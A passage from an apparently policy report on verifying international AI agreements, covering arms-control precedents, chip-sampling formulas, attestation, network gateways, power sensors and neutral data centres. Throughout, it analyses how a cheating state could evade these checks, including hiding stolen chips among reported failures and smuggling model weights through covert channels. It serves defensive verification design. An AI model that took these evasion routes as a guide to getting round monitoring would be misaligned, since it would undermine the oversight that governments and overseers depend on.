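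With a shrinking disclosure delay, the Prover commits to its records from the first day, but the Verifier may open them only after a wait, which might fall from twelve months to six and then to one. An early violation would still come to light, though late, so a delay is safer than an exemption during which nobody keeps records. But delayed disclosure would not deter a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage within the first twelve months.

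Negotiators can also change who inspects over time. An outside body might inspect first, and the rivals' own inspectors could take over once both governments are used to visits. Each year, an escrow could hold the inspectors' reports for a shorter time before the rival sees them. Alternatively, the rivals could inspect each other until an international inspectorate is ready.

### The chemical weapons timetable

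The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, set such a schedule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty. *A. Declarations*, part of the treaty's verification annex, required each state to destroy at least 1% of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. The final deadline for the original members was April 2007.

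The small first target gave states time to test their destruction plants. The annex was also meant to protect states' security during destruction, through what it calls "levelling out". Equal percentage cuts narrow the difference between unequal stockpiles. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, a difference of 12,000. Once both had destroyed 45%, the difference would be 6,600.

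Only the destruction was gradual. Each state had to declare the exact location and contents of every storage site at the start, and inspectors then checked and sealed the stocks. The negotiators thus avoided the problem that Philippe and colleagues tried to solve, probably because these states no longer depended on chemical weapons for their survival.

Both countries fell far behind schedule. Russia lacked money and missed the 1% target, and American communities opposed incinerators near their homes. A state that missed an interim target could ask for more time, but it still had to meet the next cumulative one. The treaty allowed the final deadline to move by at most five years, to April 2012, and both countries missed that date too. Russia finished in September 2017. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared munition on July 7, 2023, more than 16 years after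 the original deadline and 11 years after the latest date the treaty allowed. The U.S. Department of Defense could still describe this as on time because the country had later committed to finishing by September 30, 2023.

The other members asked for more reports and visits instead of treating the treaty as broken. They could accept the delay because the remaining weapons were in known places under inspection. AI chips that don't yet have monitors would normally keep working, so an equally long delay would be much more dangerous. Negotiators could reduce the danger by requiring chips without monitors to stay switched off after the deadline.

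The OPCW's announcement was also limited to declared stockpiles. A state can destroy everything it declared on schedule and still have undeclared weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and other countries destroyed the stockpile it declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

### The steps of the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tied each side's steps to the other's. An interim agreement in November 2013 stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 20%, and in return Iran received some of its frozen oil money in instalments. The negotiators hoped to finish a full agreement by July 2014 but needed another year, during which the interim limits stayed in force.

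Under the full deal of July 14, 2015, Iran had to act before it received most of the benefits. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. After these measures, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA confirmed on January 16, 2016 that Iran had taken them, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day. In October 2023, more sanctions were due to end and Iran was to seek ratification of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which it would apply provisionally until then. United Nations oversight of the deal was due to end in October 2025.

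The first steps worked, but the deal broke down because the United States left in May 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in July 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and was enriching uranium to 60% by April of that year. European governments kept their sanctions and Iran did not ratify the protocol, so the steps planned for October 2023 did not take place as intended. Britain, France and Germany then had the UN sanctions restored in September 2025, three weeks before the deal's final date.

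The timetable had made the most useful inspection rights provisional for eight years, so they were easy to withdraw. Applying them early was still worthwhile. Baker notes that after the United States withdrew, but before Iran stopped applying the protocol, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

The two sides could also take back much of what they had given. The United States restored sanctions, and Iran reinstalled centrifuges. A state can't take back a disclosure about AI in this way, because its rival won't forget a training method or the location of a data centre. An AI timetable therefore needs to leave disclosures that would do lasting damage until late, or keep them in escrow until the other side has made a concession that is equally hard to reverse.

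### Which checks are ready

The order in which checks are introduced also depends on which ones work. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-based ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing AI rules on a four-level scale of readiness. Physical inspection was ready, and so was power monitoring to find large computing sites. The tools a treaty would need most were generally the least mature. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, whistleblower programmes and interviews should need little preparation, but states could probably evade monitoring devices in or around chips until research advances substantially.

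| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites | Usable now, according to Ansari | Needs many people and can't be continuous |
| Measuring a site's power use | Usable now for finding large sites | Similar loads from other computing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
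| Registering chips and locating them by signal delay | Near-term | Keeping records complete; preventing false signals |
| Recording traffic between chips | Needs research | Building recorders that both states trust |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread | Replacing existing chips |
| Starting a training run only with several governments' keys | Speculative | No prototype; unclear what happens if a government doesn't answer |

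On the timetable that Ansari cites, counters inside chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035 if chipmakers began work on them in January 2027. Harack and colleagues give a shorter estimate of five years, and much of the difference comes from their choice of method. One of their two main plans uses recorders on the network around existing chips, and the other uses confidential computing, which some chips already support. They agree that new features inside chips would take years to spread.

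The assessments also differ on confidential computing. Ansari reports that current versions don't work across many processors at once, as training a large model requires. Harack and colleagues had noted in 2025 that Nvidia advertised this ability for its Blackwell chips. Even if it works, a treaty might not be able to rely on it, because a government that owns the chips can attack them in its own laboratory, and both assessments doubt that the existing protection would withstand this.

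The papers disagree most sharply about how much verification can rely on people. The RAND paper treats whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification that could each provide meaningful evidence. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programmes can help in open fields such as academic research, but not in armies or secret government projects, where a government could choose loyal staff, threaten their families or hide the work from everyone else. This objection seems right for a small research team, but a training run that needed thousands of engineers would be harder to keep secret.

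Some of these ratings are already out of date. For example, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, but Kimpson has since measured some for a single chip.

### Starting with an incomplete system

Given these delays, states could wait for better tools or start with weak ones. Baker argues for building an incomplete system early, with legal authority to close its gaps when governments become willing. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors. American and Soviet inspectors visited medium-range missile sites before their governments let them near long-range missiles. Each early step gave officials experience and made the next request less shocking.

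A weak beginning can also last a long time. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the kind that required intrusive verification. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for more than 25 years. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996, but it still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect.

States can exploit the gap in the meantime, as Iraq did when the IAEA's early inspections focused on declared facilities. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under that system. The negotiators who designed it had expected intelligence agencies to report such sites and thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel supply by themselves.

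The speed of the repair depended on the powers the IAEA already had. After 1991 it found that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and demand design information earlier, and began doing both. The changes in the Additional Protocol needed each state's ratification, which took years longer. Baker concludes that the original negotiators relied on fragile assumptions and left too little flexibility.

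This is good evidence for writing broad powers into an AI agreement from the beginning, even if inspectors seldom use them at first. It is weaker evidence that starting small is safe, because an AI violation might succeed before anyone could repair the rules. States may also refuse to accept powers whose future use they can't foresee. The negotiators of the nuclear inspections also worried that governments could use flexibility to weaken the system. An AI agreement could guard against this by letting a majority tighten checks within agreed bounds but requiring every party's consent to loosen them.

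Waiting for better tools is also risky. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could fade in about the time it takes to develop the missing tools. An early regime could count chips, inspect large sites and require daily commitments to training records, even though nobody could yet check those records fully. If better tools arrived in 2032, the Verifier could use them to check commitments made in 2027. The Prover would have to store the records until then, and the agreement would have to treat missing records as a violation.

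## Choosing how evidence is collected

Even with the right to visit any declared data centre, inspectors can't examine every chip every day. Negotiators must decide how many chips inspectors examine, how often, with which instruments, how detailed the measurements are and how much warning the Prover gets. Negotiators can adjust each of these separately, and a state that refuses one kind of intrusion may accept more of another.

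### How many chips to examine

The IAEA chooses its sample sizes with a formula that would work equally well for chips. Suppose a site has N chips, d of them are doing forbidden work, and inspectors examine n at random. Each offending chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping examination. Treating the d chips as independent, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the Verifier will accept a chance b of missing them all, the number of checks it needs is

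n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

This slightly overstates the number, because inspectors would not examine the same chip twice.

At a site with 10,000 chips, a Verifier that accepts a 5% chance of failure (b = 0.05) needs about 30 checks if 1,000 chips are in violation, but about 2,590 if only ten are. The difference in the number of checks comes entirely from the size of violation the Verifier wants to catch.

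For a training limit, the threshold determines that size. The next table uses the chip speed assumed in earlier sections and applies to a secret run that takes place entirely at this site.

| Secret run | Chips needed to finish it in 90 days | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | about 93 |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 32 | about 890 |
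| 10²² FLOP | about 3 | about 6,300 |

A tenfold cut in the threshold therefore requires almost ten times as many inspections, until inspectors are looking at most of the site. A larger stock also requires more checks. If the 320 chips could be anywhere among 100,000, the Verifier needs about 930 checks instead of 93. Sampling requires far fewer checks when the concern is that a fixed *share* of the chips is in violation. If a tenth of the chips are offending, about 30 checks will probably find one, whether the state has ten thousand chips or ten million.

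The formula also assumes that examining an offending chip always exposes it. If an examination works only a quarter of the time and ten of 10,000 chips are offending, the Verifier has only a 94% chance of catching at least one, even after examining every chip.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how few checks states have sometimes accepted. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. If a country had 500 deployed missiles and 50 carried more warheads than declared, inspectors who used all ten visits would have about a 64% chance of finding one of the 50 within a year. If only five did, the chance would be about 10%. Such a low chance was tolerable because a few extra warheads would hardly have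 changed the balance between two such large arsenals, and because satellites also monitored them. An AI agreement could copy such a small quota only if a small violation did equally little harm.

### Shavit's scheme for sampling chips

A random check is useful only if the chip keeps some trace of what it has done. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to create one using the chip's firmware, its built-in software. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies whatever part of a model's weights is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only its hash. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in innocent weights beforehand.

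Inspectors then choose chips at random from a register of who owns each chip. They visit the chips or have them sent to a neutral site, which some owners would prefer to admitting foreign inspectors. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The Prover must then explain every hash, or it fails the inspection. For each hash, it provides the matching weights and a transcript of the training that supposedly produced them. The Verifier reruns a few randomly chosen parts of that training on computers both sides trust. If each part ends close to the weights recorded for that point, the Verifier accepts the transcript and checks whether the training it describes broke any rule.

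Shavit also worked out how many chips to sample. In the simplest case, a forbidden run lasts as long as the T days between inspection rounds and uses a share c of the chips. If each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the number to sample in each round for a detection probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − c(1 − e^(−fT)))

The term 1 − e^(−fT) is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot during the run. With one snapshot every ten days and 30 days between rounds, this chance is 95%. With one every hundred days, it would be 26%, and inspectors would have to visit nearly four times as many chips. Negotiators can therefore either interrupt the chips more often or inspect more of them.

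Shavit calculated how many chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end, if the owner had 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) would take 24,300 inspections a year. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 771, and one of about 10²⁶ FLOP only 60. Catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as the H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

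These figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A snapshot from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped before exceeding the limit.

### What has changed since 2023

These estimates are now largely of historical interest. Shavit assumed ten million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million by the research group Epoch AI. On Shavit's other assumptions, that would require about 470 inspectors instead of 232. This is still affordable, but compiling a complete register of chips would be harder. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, and had located the buildings that housed just 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked for large sites, so governments could do better. But a random sample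 drawn from a register doesn't cover chips missing from it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail as thresholds are lowered.

Harack and colleagues object that sampling works only when a cheat has to modify many chips. If one altered device would give a state access to a protected group of machines, inspectors would have to find that particular device, and with d equal to 1 the formula requires them to examine 95% of the stock.

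Researchers also haven't shown that a Prover can't fake a transcript. Shavit left this problem open, noting that a government might willingly spend more on the forgery than on the original run. In April 2026, Ansari still rated such proofs as needing research. One partial defence is to make the Prover commit to its data before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights a snapshot will record. This suits pretraining, but Shavit did not see how to extend it to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so this limitation matters more than it did in 2023.

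There has been progress on a smaller problem, which is reproducing a computation exactly. Shavit expected two runs of the same training steps to diverge because of tiny differences in how chips round numbers, which would leave some room for forgery. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that many systems for running finished models can already reproduce an answer exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. This helps with checking inference, the running of finished models, more than training.

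Shavit's firmware also couldn't distinguish a model's weights from a climate simulation, so some chips would have needed an exemption. The current probes described earlier might narrow that exemption, since they can distinguish training from other work without reading the chip's memory.

### Chips that report on themselves

Remote attestation can provide evidence continuously, whereas inspectors visit only occasionally. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of the firmware and software it is running. The Verifier can check the signature from another country without knowing where the chip is.

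Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret, because a state that extracts a copy can sign whatever it likes. Shavit notes that hardware-security specialists generally expect an owner with unlimited physical access to succeed eventually, but that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. Attestation is therefore much stronger if the state knows that inspectors may examine the chip.

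Liveness pings make the attack itself harder. Like the licence renewals described earlier, each ping sends the chip a new string to sign and return at once, but pings are far more frequent. Suppose that opening and altering a chip takes six hours. If the Verifier sends one ping a day, the Prover can do the work between pings unnoticed. If it sends one a minute, the chip will miss about 360 in a row. Harack and colleagues suggest an interval of a few seconds. They would also want supply-chain checks and inspectors present at installation, because even frequent pings fail if the Prover copied the key before the pings began.

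A chip may also stop replying because it has broken. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's records from training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. Pinging more often doesn't reduce this number, and it adds false alarms from brief network faults.

The Prover could also hide stolen chips among the real failures. Suppose it removes five working chips a day and reports them as broken. The daily number of real failures varies by about ten through chance, so nobody would notice five more. After a year the Prover would have 1,825 chips, enough for a run of more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

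The Verifier could respond by asking to see the dead chips. If it picked 60 of the silent chips at random, it would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that the Prover had taken away and could not produce as a broken chip. The Verifier should therefore respond to a missed ping with a question and sometimes a visit, but not an accusation. Kimpson proposes treating alarms from current probes the same way, following the IAEA's practice of investigating an anomaly before drawing conclusions.

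### Recording a data centre's traffic

Attestation requires the Verifier to trust a chip that its rival owns and a third party made. Cankaya and colleagues designed an alternative that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and record a hash of everything that passed. The Verifier would keep the hashes. It could later pick some and require the Prover to send the original data to a guarded facility, where computers would repeat the declared work to check whether the results matched.

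The Prover fears that the part of such a device that computes the hashes will send secrets to the Verifier along with them. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, therefore gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can recompute the hashes itself. The Verifier fears that the Prover will hide messages in ordinary traffic. Internet packets have fields that the sender may fill in freely, such as port numbers, and a state could use these as a code, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. To stop either side from choosing these numbers, each commits to a value, and then both reveal their values and combine them. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a sender could otherwise signal by varying the gaps between them.

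The Verifier would not have to check many records. If a fraction q of all records is false, k random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is.

Nobody has built the device, so the paper's results are estimates. For a site with 100,000 chips answering customers' questions, the Verifier would have to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the Prover about 1,260 petabytes of original data. Hard drives for the Prover's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. The storage figures assume a separate packet and hash for every word or part of a word, so a more efficient system might need a hundredth of the space or less.

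The estimates of what could still leak are less comforting:

| Remaining way to smuggle data out | Estimated capacity for 200,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Small variations in the model's answers | About 40 megabits a second |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day |

The first channel could carry a one-terabyte model out in under three days. A rerun may not match the original answer exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and a cheating Prover can encode about 0.1 bits per token in them. The three-day estimate assumes that the whole site is busy and the Prover controls every answer. Exact reruns would close most of this channel, so the design depends heavily on the progress in reproducibility described above.

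Even a perfect gateway would only stop the result of a forbidden computation from leaving unseen. The computation could still take place, and some valuable results are tiny. A state could train a secret model inside the data centre, use it there to find a flaw in a rival's software, and send out a few hundred characters. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding recorders between the machines inside the site. They leave physical security to others, so inspectors would have to make sure that there was no hidden cable or radio. The gateway still looks worthwhile as a first product, because Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

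### Comparing the instruments

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Four include both mechanisms inside the chip and devices outside it, and the other four include neither. These methods differ mainly in how soon they would be available and who would have to reveal information.

| Instrument | Reliability against a rival state | Cost | Time to install | What it exposes |
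|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms inside chips | Potentially precise, but the state owns the chips and can attack them | Less than 1% of chip area in one design, plus years of engineering | Years, because new chips must replace old ones | Little about the work, but a good deal about the chip's design |
| Recorders on network links | Untested; may miss small or disguised messages | A few engineers for a few months to build a demonstration | Could fit existing sites once the parties trust a design | Hashes at first, and selected records later |
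| Power sensors | Good in trials at recognising training; poor at counting operations | Probably low for each sensor, more for guarding it | Short for a site meter, longer for a probe on every chip | Depends on how finely they measure |
| Human inspectors | Adaptable, but can't watch continuously | One inspector for every 1,000 chip checks a year, on Shavit's estimate | Usable now | Whatever they see and remember |

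Some of what on-chip monitoring needs already exists. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for its operations, memory use and communication. But they were designed to help engineers find faults, and the owner's software can access them, so they would suit a cooperative company better than a suspicious government. Protected areas inside ordinary processors have a discouraging record too, as researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version, SGX. A rival would want to inspect the design and manufacture of any chip it had to trust, and Harack and colleagues expect chip companies to resist this fiercely because their designs are their main advantage. Simpler chips made with older methods are easier to check but slower, which matters less in a device that sits beside the AI chip than in the AI chip itself.

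Power sensors, by contrast, can belong to the Verifier, and the Prover's software can't change their readings. But power is a poor measure of computation. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. They calculated a worst-case upper bound on hidden work of 116% of capacity, and constructed a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity without using extra energy.

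Instruments are more useful together because they fail in different ways. If a chip's counter shows that the chip is idle while a sensor shows it drawing full power, the Verifier can tell that something is wrong without knowing which reading is right. A cheat must then falsify both readings consistently. Harack and colleagues would also put cameras, microphones and vibration sensors around the machines. If properly designed, these can detect somebody opening a cabinet without revealing anything about the computation inside, so the Prover has little reason to refuse them.

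An agreement that had to start soon would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and, if a demonstration succeeded, network recorders. Mechanisms inside chips could take over some of this work in the 2030s. Negotiators would be unwise to drop inspectors then, because inspectors would catch problems such as a sensor measuring the wrong cable.

### How finely to measure

For most instruments, negotiators must also choose a resolution, which affects how much the readings reveal. Harack and colleagues report that reading a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can, under some conditions, allow someone to extract data from the model it is running, even when the chip uses confidential computing. They consider this infeasible with aggregated readings, which still allow a fair estimate of how much computing took place. Gargiulo and Kulp list related attacks in which other researchers recovered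 the structure of neural networks, and sometimes their weights, from physical signals.

Coarse readings protect the Prover, but they may not be detailed enough to catch it breaking the agreement. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256. But they had started at ten million readings a second, so the reduced rate was still about 39,000, well above the level that Harack and colleagues consider dangerous. Site meters that take two readings a second look safer, though the evidence of their performance so far comes from simulations. As a compromise, the parties could take frequent readings that only a sealed computer can access, as the next section explains.

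Exact times can also be sensitive. If several sensors record the exact moment of a loud noise or an electrical pulse, an enemy may be able to use those times to locate the sensors. That hardly matters for a commercial data centre at a known address, but an army that moved its machines around would want the times rounded or withheld.

Designers must also choose how much traffic each gateway hash covers. If the gateway hashes every packet separately, the Verifier must store a vast number of hashes, but the Prover has to regenerate only a few words to explain one. If it makes one hash a month, storage is trivial, but checking that hash means repeating a month of work. Hashes of very small units are also open to the guessing attack described earlier, since the Verifier can hash every word in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that grouping about ten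 tokens, or a hundred packets, into each hash would prevent this.

Governments have limited sensor resolution by treaty before. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take pictures. It limits ordinary and video cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, infrared sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres. At 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but can't make out much detail on either. Members may examine one another's aircraft and sensors to check that they comply. The treaty has been in force since 2002, but its two most important members have left, the United States in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

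A power sensor would need a similar examination. A promise to discard the fine readings would not reassure a Prover, because the Verifier could keep a copy. A better approach would be to build in a filter that smooths the signal before the sensor records it, and to let the Prover's engineers test one sensor from each batch.

American and Soviet negotiators faced a harder version of the same problem with missile tests. During a test, a missile transmits measurements of its own performance, called telemetry. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, required each side to broadcast all of these measurements and hand over recordings after the flight. It banned encryption, with limited exceptions. The data helped the other side work out how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it could release, both of which START limited. New START did not limit the weight, and its inspectors counted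 the actual warheads on a missile, so it required much less telemetry, from an equal number of launches on each side and no more than five a year.

The change suggests that AI negotiators should agree on a rule before deciding how much detail the sensors may capture. If a rule only forbids training at a certain site, the sensors need to detect training, but they don't need to measure how much took place or identify the model it produced. A Prover can fairly object to any instrument that collects this extra information.

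### How much notice to give

Advance notice gives the Prover time to hide secrets unrelated to the agreement, but also to hide violations. New START dealt with this by requiring early notice of an inspection but not of its location. Inspectors had to announce their visit at least 32 hours before reaching the country, and they named the base only after they arrived. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles and launchers at that base, which left it almost no time to prepare the site.

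The same procedure would work for counting chips, which are slow to move. Suppose a crew can take 500 chips an hour out of their racks. If the Verifier names the site 24 hours ahead, the crew can remove 12,000 chips, enough for a whole hidden cluster. If everything must stay in place starting one hour after the Verifier names the site, the crew can remove only 500, and a camera at the gate would probably record the lorry carrying them away.

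Short-notice inspections are much less useful for finding out what the chips were doing, because an operator can stop a training run and erase the memory in minutes, long before an inspector arrives. To check activity, the Verifier needs evidence recorded before the warning, such as Shavit's snapshots, the gateway's hashes or the commitments described in the previous section. It can then request a particular record electronically, without warning, and send an inspector only if the answer is late or wrong.

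Remote checks also continue when people can't travel. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Sensors could have kept reporting during the three years when both countries still participated but no inspector visited, though they would not have kept Russia in the treaty. A state can also switch sensors off, but if they had been sending regular signed replies, its rival would know within seconds.

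## Choosing what is revealed and to whom

A recorder on a data centre's cables can capture everything that passes through them, but the Verifier's government may only need to know whether the site is complying. Negotiators can therefore agree to collect a lot of evidence but reveal very little of it. They must decide how much evidence leaves the Prover's control, how to examine the rest, and who receives the findings.

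### How much leaves the Prover's hands

The options differ enormously in size. The examples below are invented, and they assume that a human assessor reads 250 words a minute.

| What leaves the Prover's hands | Example over one year | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no result | One verdict a day | 365 |
| Summary figures | One 32-bit reading of a site's power use every hour | 280,000 |
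| Selected records | 1,000 records of 4,000 characters each | 32 million |
| Supervised human access | One assessor reading six hours a day for 200 days | 860 million read, far fewer remembered |
| Full data | One copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each | 8 trillion |

Leaking the whole model through daily verdicts would take about 22 billion years, so a Prover that mainly fears the theft of its model can accept them with little worry. But the verdicts must come at a fixed time. If the Verifier's software could choose the minute at which it answered, the timing of each answer could carry about ten extra bits, because a day has 1,440 minutes and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

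The amount of data revealed is a poor guide to harm when the secret is an idea. A new training method might fit on a page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. That is less than a tenth of the size of the hourly power readings, but the page would be much more useful to a rival.

Nuclear specialists have worked for decades on inspection methods that reveal only a pass or fail result. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but detailed measurements would also reveal a lot about its design. An information barrier is a sealed computer that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed criteria and lights a green or red lamp. Britain and Norway built one together in a project that began in 2007.

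The host of such an inspection worries that the computer will store the measurements, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build ten identical units. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a 90% chance that it is among the nine.

Harack and colleagues would treat detailed sensor readings from AI chips similarly. A sealed computer could take the rapid power readings that could otherwise expose a model, and report only whether the chip was training.

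### What a yes-or-no answer can give away

Even one bit can reveal a secret if the Verifier chooses the question. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the Verifier tests whether the Prover's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. If the answer is no, the Verifier learns how to hide its vehicles.

A series of yes-or-no questions can reveal much more than a single one. Suppose that an army has a secret data centre somewhere in a country of ten million square kilometres. The Verifier could ask whether the data centre is in the northern half, then which half of that half, and so on. After 24 answers it would know the location to within a square kilometre, because halving the country 24 times divides it into 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, parts. At one answer a day, this would take less than a month.

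No Prover would knowingly answer such questions, but a Verifier could hide them inside a test of something else. For example, to find undeclared data centres, the parties might use a sealed computer to compare the Prover's declared electricity grid with the Verifier's own estimates. By adjusting its estimates and watching the results, the Verifier could work out where the largest loads are. The Prover might also learn how much the Verifier's satellites had seen.

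The main defence is for both sides to read the test software before it runs, so that the Prover can refuse a question about camouflage. However, a refusal suggests the subject is sensitive, and other governments may take it as a sign of guilt. Agreeing on the permitted subjects before a dispute arises would help.

Limiting the number of answers also helps. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so the army's data centre could still be anywhere in an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. Making the Verifier submit every question in advance prevents it from basing questions on earlier answers, but 24 well-chosen questions can still locate the site. Releasing one verdict for a whole set of tests is safer. A hundred tests would then reveal one bit instead of a hundred, but after a failure the Verifier wouldn't know which test the Prover had failed.

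These defences work least well for algorithms. A Verifier could write a test for each training technique it knows of, and together the results would reveal the Prover's methods. If the Prover reads the tests first, it can write code that passes them and still breaks the rule. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to keep proposing tests to each other until they find some both can accept, but say they don't know where this would end.

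### Checking secret data in a neutral data centre

The parties need somewhere to run such tests on data that neither can be allowed to copy. Harack and colleagues propose using confidential computing in a neutral data centre that both sides control. Suppose that the Prover must show that a training run used no banned data. The check could work like this:

1. During the run, equipment in the Prover's data centre hashes the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Both states receive the hashes, which commit the Prover to its records.
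2. The Prover encrypts the records and sends them to the neutral data centre. The Verifier encrypts its tests and sends them too.
3. A chip in the neutral data centre uses remote attestation to prove what software it is running. Each side confirms that this is the version it inspected, and only then releases the key to its own data.
4. The software decrypts the records in protected memory, hashes them again and compares the results with the original hashes. If they differ, the Prover has sent something other than what it used.
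5. If they match, the software runs the Verifier's tests on the records.
6. Both sides receive the agreed result, and the data centre deletes the records.

These tests examine the data itself, whereas a power sensor gives only indirect evidence. At older sites, the network recorders described earlier could produce the hashes. The neutral data centre could be fairly small, since repeating 0.1% of the work of a million chips would take about 1,000 chips of the same kind.

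Both states would still have to trust the chip and the software it runs. The chip's manufacturer might have built in a back door, and the inspected software might contain a flaw that only one side has noticed. As described earlier, a state with unrestricted access to a chip may also defeat the protection that remote attestation relies on, so neither state would want the other to host the checks.

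Under their proposal, the data centre would be in a country not closely aligned with either side, and nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. A Prover could abuse that right to stop a test it was about to fail. The agreement could then treat the check as unfinished and require the Prover to resubmit the same records, using the original hashes to confirm that they matched. Building several such centres in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its centre.

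Nobody has shown that such a data centre could keep out the most capable intelligence services. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), confidential computing already works on a limited scale for low-sensitivity data, using Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Extremely sensitive data would require serious investment in security, and a widely usable system might take a few years of intense effort. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, even small clusters that two states could secure together still have to be built.

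Disconnecting the neutral data centre from every network would make theft harder. But the parties' monitoring equipment could then no longer send reports out, so they would need another way to check that nobody had tampered with it. Even with better security, the tests would still have a gap if a model uses the internet while it works. Information can pass in and out through the websites and tools it uses, and the records may not be enough to establish what happened.

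### Proofs that don't depend on trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version for checking warheads in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Inspectors send neutrons through a warhead and count how many reach each detector. Beforehand, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, the pattern and its negative add up to the same count at every detector, so the inspectors see only a blank image.

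The host could try to cheat by loading detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, it must prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind the warhead under test and which goes behind one they know to be genuine. A cheating host has a 50% chance of being caught in each trial and a 97% chance over five trials.

For AI, the Prover commits to a model's weights and then produces a mathematical proof that this model gave a certain answer to a certain input. The Verifier can check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

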